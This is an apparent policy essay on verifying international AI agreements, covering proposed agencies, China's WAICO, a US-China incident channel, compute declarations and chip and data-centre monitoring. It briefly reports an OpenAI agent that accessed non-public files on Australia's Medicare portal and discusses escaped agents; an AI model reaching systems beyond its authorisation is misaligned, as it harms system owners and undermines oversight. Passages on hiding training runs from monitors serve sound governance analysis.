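*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the most detailed case for an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, the agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help members share the technology's benefits. Belfield proposes building it in five phases. First, national AI safety institutes test new models. Second, they share data and methods. Third, governments agree common standards at AI summits. Fourth, the agency begins monitoring by comparing what companies publish with what they promised and what independent testers found. Only in the fifth phase does it try out audits and inspections of data centres.

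This order is realistic because inspection powers grow slowly. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield's first phase has begun, since British and American institutes test leading models, but the later phases depend on governments that have so far agreed to very little.

After the idea of an "IAEA for AI" spread in 2023, critics argued that states don't agree about AI's dangers the way they did about those of nuclear weapons, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that the leading states already see frontier AI as a national security problem, and that testing will produce evidence about its other dangers. A trained model may be intangible, he says, but training one requires enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He also cites assessments that rate the IAEA as remarkably successful.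 His answer about intangibility is the strongest, at least for large training runs.

The bigger weakness is membership. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to export controls on chips, and fears of espionage. Members would refuse to export the most advanced chips to countries the agency had not found compliant, which might lead countries that buy American chips to join. But an agency without China could not tell the United States what Chinese laboratories were doing, and China would have no reason to believe its reports on American ones.

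Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a different new organisation, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has long worked with private industry. The new body would rely mainly on a network monitoring data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities, and would visit others when the data looked odd or a member asked. An unexplained jump in computing could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no state would have to make an accusation. In the past, states were often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful patron. The design is sensible for a treaty with many members, but some of the dispute over accusations would shift to who sets the trigger.

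A new agency also needs a board. The IAEA's board, as Wasil and colleagues describe it, has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. An AI board on the same pattern would guarantee seats to the United States and China, the two states it would most often discuss. Scher and colleagues propose a two-country council, which may be necessary to get both to join but would leave other members depending on them.

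### The United Nations and China's new organisation

A UN body could offer places to nearly every state, and the Call for Control asks UN members to explore one. The UN's current AI bodies are much weaker. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that neither its scientific panel nor its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July, can produce binding rules. The IAEA's experience suggests that a UN inspectorate would also have limited power. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone, and the United States and China can each veto the Council's response.

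China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan, and their number had grown to 38 by August. China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (10 November 2026). Russia's prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement, as Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November, though Moscow still had to notify China. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so one more would be enough if Russia's acceptance counts.

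WAICO has no inspection role. Magliveras lists its functions as matching suppliers of AI with users, training people, aligning rules and technical standards, conducting joint research, promoting global governance, and working with other international organisations, all limited to civilian AI. The council may create subsidiary bodies, which could include a technical committee, but none of the listed functions obliges a member to admit anyone to a laboratory.

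Its structure would have to change before a sceptic trusted its inspectors. Every member has one vote, and the council can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, so China cannot formally block a decision alone. But Sytnik, a Russian member of an expert council on the BRICS group, points out in *Интеллектуальное большинство* that the agreement provides no permanent independent scientific body and no compulsory arbitration. Companies and individuals may donate with the council's approval, and there is no limit on one donor's share. An inspectorate funded this way could take money from a company it inspects.

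No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO, and Singapore was still considering its invitation in September. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the same event that every nation needs a seat at the table. However, Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system may lose their place in Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. Kazakhstan belongs to both. If governments have to choose a camp when they join, neither camp will easily supply neutral inspectors for the other.

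### Using institutions that already exist

Giving the work to an established body would save years of negotiation. The OPCW, which has 193 members and its own chemists, is the obvious candidate for questions about chemical weapons. In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, Sofi (2026) notes that the OPCW wants AI companies to work with it but cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its test results. Governments would have to give it that power. It could then judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a nerve agent, but it would still need different staff to check a training run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against adding AI to the IAEA's duties, which already include about 3,000 verification activities a year.

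National institutes have more of the right expertise. Ten countries and the EU formed an international network of them, which includes the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore but not China. The British and American institutes also agreed to exchange staff and run at least one joint test. Whether a foreign government can rely on such tests depends on how it can audit them. However the tests are audited, it is a problem that the institutes work for governments. If a government is secretly breaking an agreement, its own institute will either not know about the violation or not report it.

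Belfield discusses a compromise that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which an international organisation certifies each country's system of regulation. Bodies for civil aviation and shipping work in a broadly similar way. Foreign inspectors would see few company secrets, because they would mostly examine the regulator. They could catch a careless or understaffed regulator, but would be much less likely to catch one that helps its government cheat.

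Regional bodies are further from being ready to inspect. Kao Kim Hourn, the secretary-general of ASEAN, said in July that ASEAN's AI safety network would be formally established within the year. He described collaboration among governments, universities and companies but did not mention inspection (Kao 2026, *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN*).

### Finding and keeping inspectors

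Any of these bodies would compete with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the annual pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Unlike chemical weapons inspectors, AI inspectors would have many private employers to leave for. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits staff to seven years.

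The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Paying the same number of AI inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, a little over half the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Pay rules are a bigger obstacle than the total cost, because international organisations pay by civil service grades, and members may not want inspectors to earn more than their ministers. Not every inspector needs to be a leading engineer. A technician could be trained to count chips and read meters, though judging a model's test results may take a specialist.

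Borrowing staff, as ABACC does, spreads the cost and keeps inspectors in touch with a fast-moving field, but they then return to employers with an interest in what they saw. A treaty could bar them from working for a competing developer for a year or two after an inspection and pay them during that time. Mixed teams would make reports easier to believe. If an American and a Chinese inspector sign the same report, each government can question its own inspector about it.

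### When each option is the better choice

Mutual inspection suits two states that mainly fear each other and have similar amounts to open to inspection. It needs no new organisation, and each side gets evidence from people it trusts. If the two states expect their relations to worsen at times, they should add a small joint secretariat to keep the records and equipment. If they want other countries to believe the results, they should also have an outside body check them.

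A new treaty body makes more sense once many states take on the same duties and none has the resources to inspect all the others. It should include both leading AI powers and have enough funders to survive the withdrawal of any one member. If either power stays out, the body may still be useful for setting standards, but it can't resolve the two powers' suspicion of each other.

An existing organisation is the better choice for a narrow question that its staff already understand, such as whether a model's answers would help someone make a chemical weapon. Its members would still have to agree to give it any extra powers it needed.

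Neighbouring states could share a regional inspectorate if they host data centres for foreign companies and each has too few specialists to inspect them alone. They would have to be willing to admit each other's officials. They would also need an arrangement like the one between the IAEA and ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspectorate, before the companies' home governments would rely on its findings.

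National institutes are the quickest option and are good enough among allies who already share sensitive information. Between rivals, they can prepare the evidence as long as the other side's inspectors can choose a sample of the work and repeat it.

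## Declarations and incident reports between states

Declarations and incident reports need separate rules. A declaration comes on a schedule, and a government can spend months preparing it. It gives inspectors figures to check, without which they could describe a data centre but not find discrepancies. When something goes wrong, a government may have to send an incident report within hours, often before anyone understands the problem.

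### What a declaration would contain

AI negotiators could adapt the physical inventory listing, a form nuclear inspectors already use. In it, a facility itemises its nuclear material by type, quantity, location and form, and notes any changes since the last report. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether this and 23 other tools that the IAEA uses to judge national nuclear programmes could have AI equivalents, without taking a side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Krawec's AI version of the listing would cover a data centre's chips, other processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Companies would send it confidentially to a central authority.

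The networking and cooling items on that list are useful too. Networking equipment indicates whether thousands of chips can work together on one training run, and the cooling system limits how hard they can all work at once. Hardware shows only a country's computing capacity, so a useful declaration would also cover the computations the country has run.

| Entry | What the state would declare | What others could compare it with |
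|---|---|---|
| Chips | The number of each type at each site, with owners and main users | Factory and export records, and the previous declaration |
| Data centres | Location, power capacity and opening date | Satellite images and electricity records |
| Runs above the threshold | Planned dates, chips and FLOP, then the actual figures | The computing time available at the site |
| Tests | The model version, the test and the date | The list of runs, and models on public release |

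Two states can often describe the same thing, which makes their entries easier to check. If one declares that it exported 20,000 chips and the other declares that it imported 18,000, the difference of 2,000 needs explaining. American export licences give Washington this kind of figure for China, but it is becoming less useful. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best American AI chip they may buy, as they tried to build their own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the United States had just tightened its rules on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Both declarations could easily omit rented chips, so the host state and the customer's state should each list them.

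Secrecy could limit what a state discloses in the entry on tests. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the government will keep its benchmark for cyber capabilities classified, because the thresholds could reveal how it attacks and defends networks. The United States could therefore tell China that a model had been tested, but probably not how it scored.

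### Checking that the numbers add up

The chips in the earlier training-run example average 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 40 per cent of their maximum. A chip-day is one of these chips running for one day.

4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip-day

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take 100,000 chips about 29 days. A state that reported every January could start and finish the run in February, and other states would not learn of it for eleven months. Under the IAEA's more demanding agreement, states submit formal reports once a year, although Krawec notes that they may report quarterly or monthly under a separate voluntary scheme. AI declarations would need to be at least that frequent, and states would also need to give notice of large runs before they start.

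The same arithmetic can show that a declaration doesn't add up. Over 90 days, a site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available. Its government declares the training run from the earlier example, which used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 4.5 million chip-days at 40 per cent use. It also declares 1.2 million chip-days for serving customers and 0.3 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves about 3 million chip-days unaccounted for.

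9.0 − (4.5 + 1.2 + 0.3) = 3.0 million chip-days

The missing 3 million chip-days would be enough for a second run just above the reporting threshold. But the gap may be partly innocent, since the declared run would have taken 6 million chip-days if it averaged only 30 per cent use, which would account for half the gap. The number format matters too, because an Nvidia H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A declaration that omits average use and number format makes it easy for a dishonest state to explain away a gap and leaves an honest one unable to clear itself.

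### Where nuclear accounting stops being a guide

The IAEA has a formal version of this sum, the material balance:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors compare a state's figures with their own measurements to detect loss or diversion. The same accounting works well for chips. If a site starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000, an inspector should find 115,000 at the end. Chips are in one way easier to account for than uranium, because they are separate items with serial numbers and don't need to be weighed.

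Computation is harder to check after the fact than uranium. An inspector who visits in June can still weigh uranium that arrived in January, but can't recount January's chip-days. Unused chip-days are gone and used ones leave only records, so the check depends on logs or meters that were running at the time. A material balance doesn't work for models at all, because stealing a copy of a model's weights leaves the original in place, while diverting uranium leaves a shortfall.

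Small accounting errors become more dangerous as the number of chips grows. A site that runs 100,000 chips all year uses 36.5 million chip-days, so an 8 per cent error in its accounts could hide an entire run of 10^26 FLOP. For a country with a million such chips, a 0.8 per cent error would be enough. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at the largest plants, where a tiny percentage of a year's plutonium can exceed what a bomb requires.

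Krawec rates hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now because they would need a central body with the power to make companies report. That obstacle seems smaller than she suggests, since two governments could exchange lists directly, each using its own law to require its own companies to report. The United States and Russia directly exchanged figures on their long-range nuclear forces under New START.

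Krawec rates a database of public information as the most feasible tool. The IAEA's version gathers news reports, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI version could collect model releases, patents and hardware shipping records, and independent researchers could build it without any government's consent. It would be unlikely to reveal a secret run, but it might turn up a released model that matches no declared run. Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. The gaps would also be uneven, since companies that publish a lot would get more scrutiny than a military laboratory that publishes nothing.

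### How better algorithms empty a threshold

Other states can learn less each year from declarations, even if these are complete and accurate. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability halves each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP three years later. A company could train it in less than four days on the same 100,000 chips, or in the original 29 days on 12,500 chips. Either way, the run would fall below the threshold and would not have to be declared, although the model could do everything its predecessor could.

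Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would then collect more and more reports on ordinary work. They could instead require each state to declare its ten largest runs, whatever their size. That rule keeps pace with better algorithms, though a country with a small AI industry would have to reveal fairly trivial projects. A third option is to require a declaration whenever tests find a dangerous ability, even in a small model, but this works only if developers test their small models. The ten-runs rule is probably the best of these because it is hard to evade and needs no annual negotiation. A state could still make a run look smaller by moving work into post-training, so the declaration form should ask about both pre-training and post-training.

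### What happens when reporting is voluntary

Companies already declare a lot without a treaty. Krawec points to system cards, which developers publish to describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. These have spread among the leading companies since 2019. She thinks companies could add incident reports, audits they have taken part in and detailed results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She rates this as moderately feasible because it depends on the companies' willingness, and suggests that governments could encourage them by warning of legislation. However, with voluntary disclosure each company chooses what to leave out.

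States have a longer and worse record of making such reports. In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The convention's text does not require the reports, and in most years since then fewer than half of the members have sent one, although participation has improved recently. Some governments lack the staff, and others have little to report. Other members can learn almost nothing from a missing report, because a poor country without laboratories looks the same as one with something to hide.

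States that do report may still lie. The Soviet Union took part in the early exchanges while running a huge secret biological weapons programme, and no inspectorate existed to check its forms. Voluntary AI declarations would probably have the same problems unless filing was very easy and somebody compared the entries. Most states have no frontier developers and could tick a box to say so. A missing form from a state with large data centres would then stand out.

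### What an incident report has to do

An incident report tells another government that something has happened which may affect it. The hard part is agreeing on what should trigger a report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. Negotiators could define an incident by the harm done or by the cause, but investigators may need weeks to establish either. States could report sooner if the trigger were an AI system entering a foreign network without permission, or a developer losing control of a system able to do so. That definition would produce some trivial reports, but the early warning would be worth it.

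The first notice should go directly to the affected state, to an office staffed day and night. A central body could then warn all other states, because one escaped agent may reach computers in ten countries and a hotline between two capitals would alert at most one of them.

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations are a useful model for reporting deadlines. They expect governments to assess urgent reports of disease within 48 hours and, if the event may be an international emergency, to notify the organisation within another 24. An AI agent can do a great deal in three days, so governments might have to send a first notice before any assessment and correct it later. Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about, and the United States still has no specific federal duty for companies to report them. An agreement therefore needs one deadline for the company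 and another for the state.

The sender can reasonably withhold how its model works and who its customers are. The recipient needs to know when the agent was active, which systems it touched, which network addresses it used and whether it is still running. The recipient also needs to know about the flaw that let the agent in so that it can repair it. Wider publication would help criminals, so the sender should describe the flaw only to the affected state until the repair is complete.

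The recipient also has to believe the report. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that agents inside its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. A state that had launched an attack could claim it was an accident. Logs from the original test would make a truthful report more convincing, especially if the developer had stored a fingerprint of them with a third party before anyone knew of the incident.

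### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for such notices, but have published almost none of these details. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society, that effort did not continue after the American administration changed, mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it and neither side had brought in an institution with both technical skill and authority.

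The current dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. According to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent set it up during talks from 20 to 23 September 2026 and held the first session then. Some reports, including Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, describe the talks planned for November as the first. The Chinese account is more likely to be right, because the White House also called the November talks the "next exchange".

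The two governments announced the results after Xi's visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their nearly identical statements side by side. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI. Neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other.

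Bessent gave a little more detail in a speech on 10 November. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, quotes him as saying that each country would be able to notify the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. That wording may leave out some important cases, such as an American criminal misusing a Chinese open model. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release.

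The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what these would be or when negotiations would happen. The understanding on human involvement in military decisions is no firmer, since VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement after the talks included it. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November or the leaders' meeting replaced it.

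It is also unclear who would answer a call. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both Washington and Beijing. The American centre that knows most about testing frontier models has no regulatory power and relies on voluntary agreements with companies, while Bessent has the president's confidence but a small staff. China divides the work among several ministries and has no evaluator with clear authority. An official who received a warning might have to call several agencies before finding someone who could understand it.

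Godek and Elmgren's published proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would fill many of these gaps. It recommends a standing body to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, while existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. The announced arrangement covers information exchange and promises a means of notification. Neither government has published any provision for shared definitions or for a joint review after an incident, and without such a review neither side could learn whether the other's first account was true.

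Godek and Elmgren base their design partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks are a fair precedent, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The AI dialogue is similarly vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks, and the current trade truce needs renewing by 10 January. The two governments would be wise to agree to keep the incident channel open even if they suspend everything else.

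### The Medicare portal as a test

The wording of such rules can determine whether an incident must be reported, as the case of the OpenAI agent that opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows. A duty to report "serious harm" might not have covered it, since unauthorised access to statistical files need not injure anyone. A duty to report contact with another government's systems would have applied as soon as the developer knew that its agent had entered one. The US-China channel would not have helped Australia, which is not a party to it.

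Whether a deadline would have helped depends on how long the company took to discover that the agent had gained access, and how long it then took for Australia to hear about it. Suppose, for illustration, that discovery took 60 days and notification another 30. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would cut the total from 90 days to 63. Most of the delay would remain, because a notification rule can't take effect until somebody notices the incident.

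A duty to review the logs of every agent test each week would have more effect. Reviewers who did their work properly would find the access within seven days, and with the three-day rule Australia would hear within ten. If the company had found the access at once and then kept quiet, the three-day deadline alone would solve the problem. Governments should write both duties into an agreement, since they cannot know in advance which delay they will face. The log review is harder to enforce from abroad, because a foreign government can see that a notice came late but not that nobody was reading the logs.

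## Monitoring AI chips and data centres

A declared number of chips is useful only if another state has a measurement to compare it with. Satellites can take some measurements without anyone's permission, while others come from a sensor clamped to a power cable inside a building that the host controls. In general, methods that reveal more about what the chips are computing need the agreement of more people.

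| Method | Who must cooperate | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody | In use |
| Electricity records | The power company and usually its government | Usable now |
| Chip tracking | Chip makers, sellers and owners | Trade data usable now, full tracking not set up |
| Attestation by the chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and the host | Needs research |
| Power sensors | The host, for installation and reference recordings | Tested on single chips |
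| Network recorders | The host, and engineers from both sides to vet the device | Designed but not built |
| Re-running samples | The developer, and a computing site that both sides trust | Early research systems |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | The host, which must leave staff free to talk | Usable now |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts the technical methods in much the same way and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are still in research and development.

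### Looking from outside

Analysts can recognise large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43 per cent of very large American commercial buildings have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a smaller building stands out. At a 1-megawatt site, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. The 10-megawatt limit for reliable detection is based on a single public analysis, in which a computer program recognised every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites reliably.

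Electricity records offer another clue, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so a constant load of 10 megawatts is only a reason to look more closely at a site. Concealment makes both methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and the larger of these could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

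A state's *national technical means* include the satellites and other remote sensors it operates itself. In Cold War treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking compliance, and in some treaties they also promised not to deliberately hide things from them. Without a promise not to hide things, a state could accept a limit on missiles and then cover its missile sites without breaking the agreement.

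In the Alva Myrdal Centre's treaty database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference with means of verification and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty with such clauses would be novel. That is overstated, because the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty (not yet in force) are both multilateral and forbid interference.

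An AI treaty would have to list the monitoring methods it protects. Most governments could accept satellite photographs of a data centre, but not a foreign agency breaking into its network to read the logs, which would look much like the start of an attack.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to each other, probably because the superpowers had satellites, while an international agency has to ask for cameras and seals on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses both, and the nuclear test-ban organisation has a worldwide monitoring system of 337 facilities. Smaller states would probably gain most from similar equipment in data centres, since they would otherwise depend on what the United States or China chose to tell them.

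### Following chips from the factory

Data centres become harder to find as developers learn to split a training run among many small sites. Partly for that reason, MIRI's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommends concentrating on the chips, starting at the few factories that make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that records each chip as it passes through fabrication, testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Under this system, sellers refuse to transfer chips anywhere else, and any factory that inspectors cannot track has to stop production.

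Inspectors at the data centre count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. MIRI's *Summary* of the survey says states could begin this almost immediately. Using signal delay to check a chip's location is less intrusive, but it relies on a secret key inside the chip. If a well-funded intelligence service extracted the key, nobody could trust the chip's reported location.

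Tracking shows where chips are but not what they are used for. It would also start late, because millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace all but about a million of them to their owners, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is very high, since a million chips like those in the earlier examples could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

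Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the missing chips. Many of the factory records are in Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise. As Chinese companies make more of their own chips, a count that begins in Taiwan would also miss a growing share of the chips Washington wants to count, unless China opened its own factories to inspectors.

### Attestation by the chip

An attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about its identity, condition or use. When the chip starts up, it checks that its system software is an approved version, a feature called secure boot. That software then records the code and data behind each result, and the chip signs the record with a private key. An inspector with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed the record and that nobody has changed it since.

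Baker and colleagues consider this the most revealing method, because every other technical method infers a chip's activity from outside. It is also the hardest to trust, because a Chinese inspector would have to believe a signature from an American chip, and an American inspector would have to believe one from a Huawei chip. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. Software updates can fix some flaws, but fixing a hardware flaw usually requires replacing the chip. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

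Under some designs, a chip would not run without a valid licence. That could make hidden data centres useless, but it would also let whoever controlled the licences shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that power.

### Sensors and recorders beside the chips

Separate devices avoid some of these problems. Both sides can examine a simple sensor more easily than a frontier chip, and technicians can add it to chips already in use. The most active work in the past year has been on measuring electric current. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, which leaves a pattern in the current that a chip answering users' questions does not produce.

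*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used five-second recordings from an Nvidia H200 chip running seventeen open models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that the resulting software identified training with 97 per cent accuracy, even on model families that were not among its examples. It did worse against some disguises it had not encountered, but an additional test raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

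Kimpson tested a different approach, which the MIRI survey had described. He trained software only on permitted work, and it raised an alarm at anything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip with a probe around its supply cable. On the test day, the software caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

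This result is promising, but the experiment was small. The model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and nobody adapted the hidden training to defeat the detector. The method also needs accurate recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings omit some of that work, constant false alarms will reveal the mistake, but if they include forbidden work, the monitor may miss later cheating with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely, which requires much more access than attaching a sensor.

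Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings limit hidden computation only weakly on their own, but more tightly if the host accepts further restrictions.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting a network recorder on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The design has not yet been built. The recorder would compute cryptographic fingerprints of all the traffic and send only these to the inspectors. The inspectors would later select some fingerprints, the host would supply the underlying data, and a secure facility would check whether the data match the fingerprints and the declared work. A passive splitter, which divides the light in a cable, would let the host confirm that the inspectors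 receive only fingerprints.

The recorder is meant to stop the results of an undeclared training run from leaving the building by cable unnoticed. It would not prevent the run itself, and the site would also need physical monitoring to stop anyone from carrying the results out. The designers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Baker and colleagues would place recorders between servers, or even between individual chips, to capture much more. The strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chip.

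The MIRI survey describes a simpler approach, which is to limit how fast chips can exchange data over the network. States could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with everything else. This would hinder large training runs, in which chips exchange huge amounts of data, but chips could still answer users in text, which takes little outside data. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code, though it would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication.

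In November 2024 the survey also estimated that engineers could take less than two years to design and test a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and monitors it. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed checks based on this idea as needing research and development.

### Running part of the work again

A developer can save a model's weights at regular intervals during training, keep the data used in between, and give inspectors cryptographic fingerprints of both. Inspectors later pick a few intervals at random, and a secure computer repeats the declared calculations from the saved weights to check whether it reaches the next saved weights. A match is good evidence that the developer did the declared work. The chips may have done other work too, so inspectors would still need power or network readings to check how much work the chips did in total.

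Two computers can produce slightly different numbers from the same calculation. Inspectors have to allow for these differences, but allowing for larger ones makes it easier to forge records. Baker and colleagues say the method needs further tests to catch forged records and the problem is not yet fully solved.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that lets companies check the work of a firm they pay to train or run a model. The system divides the model into blocks of layers and records the values that pass between them. The client can then choose a block for a secure processor to recompute. Each block is small, so the processor does not have to repeat the whole run. This works commercially if the client trusts the processor's maker. The United States and China would first have to find a maker, or build a computing site, that they both trusted.

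### People who know

Large AI projects employ many people who might notice a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Under a whistleblower programme, staff could see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, meet inspectors regularly and report violations anonymously, perhaps for a reward. The meetings should include everyone, because an employer could easily identify a single employee who asked for one. In interviews, inspectors would ask many employees a narrow set of agreed questions and look for contradictions.

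Staff can reveal things that a sensor at a declared site would miss, such as a second project somewhere else. But a lack of reports is weak evidence that there is no secret project, because a government could restrict one to a small, loyal group, and an engineer in an authoritarian state may risk prison by talking. Relying on staff would therefore tend to reveal more about open societies than closed ones, an objection Washington would probably raise in any negotiation. AI systems are also taking over more of the engineering, so there may be fewer people to ask.

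### Where the three main studies disagree

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods in six layers: attestation, network recorders, power sensors combined with re-running, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could check compliance on its own, so a state that cheated would have to get past all six. Satellite images only supplement the six layers. In their working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues warn that a state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

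Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification difficult. They assumed that developers could split training among distant sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which treaties might have to cover too. They still found that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. One workable scheme for verifying rules on data-centre computation would need special-purpose devices in the data centres and a jointly verified site for examining confidential data. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify even after five years of work. Harack and colleagues recommend starting research and policy changes now to reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

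The studies differ most on what states could do today. The MIRI survey says that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, while Harack and colleagues say that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation. They seem to disagree mainly because they assume different amounts of access. The MIRI survey assumes that governments have enough political will to let inspectors into data centres to make up for missing technology, whereas Harack and colleagues assume that hosts have military secrets on the same chips and would probably refuse. The second assumption is more realistic for the United States and China in late 2026.

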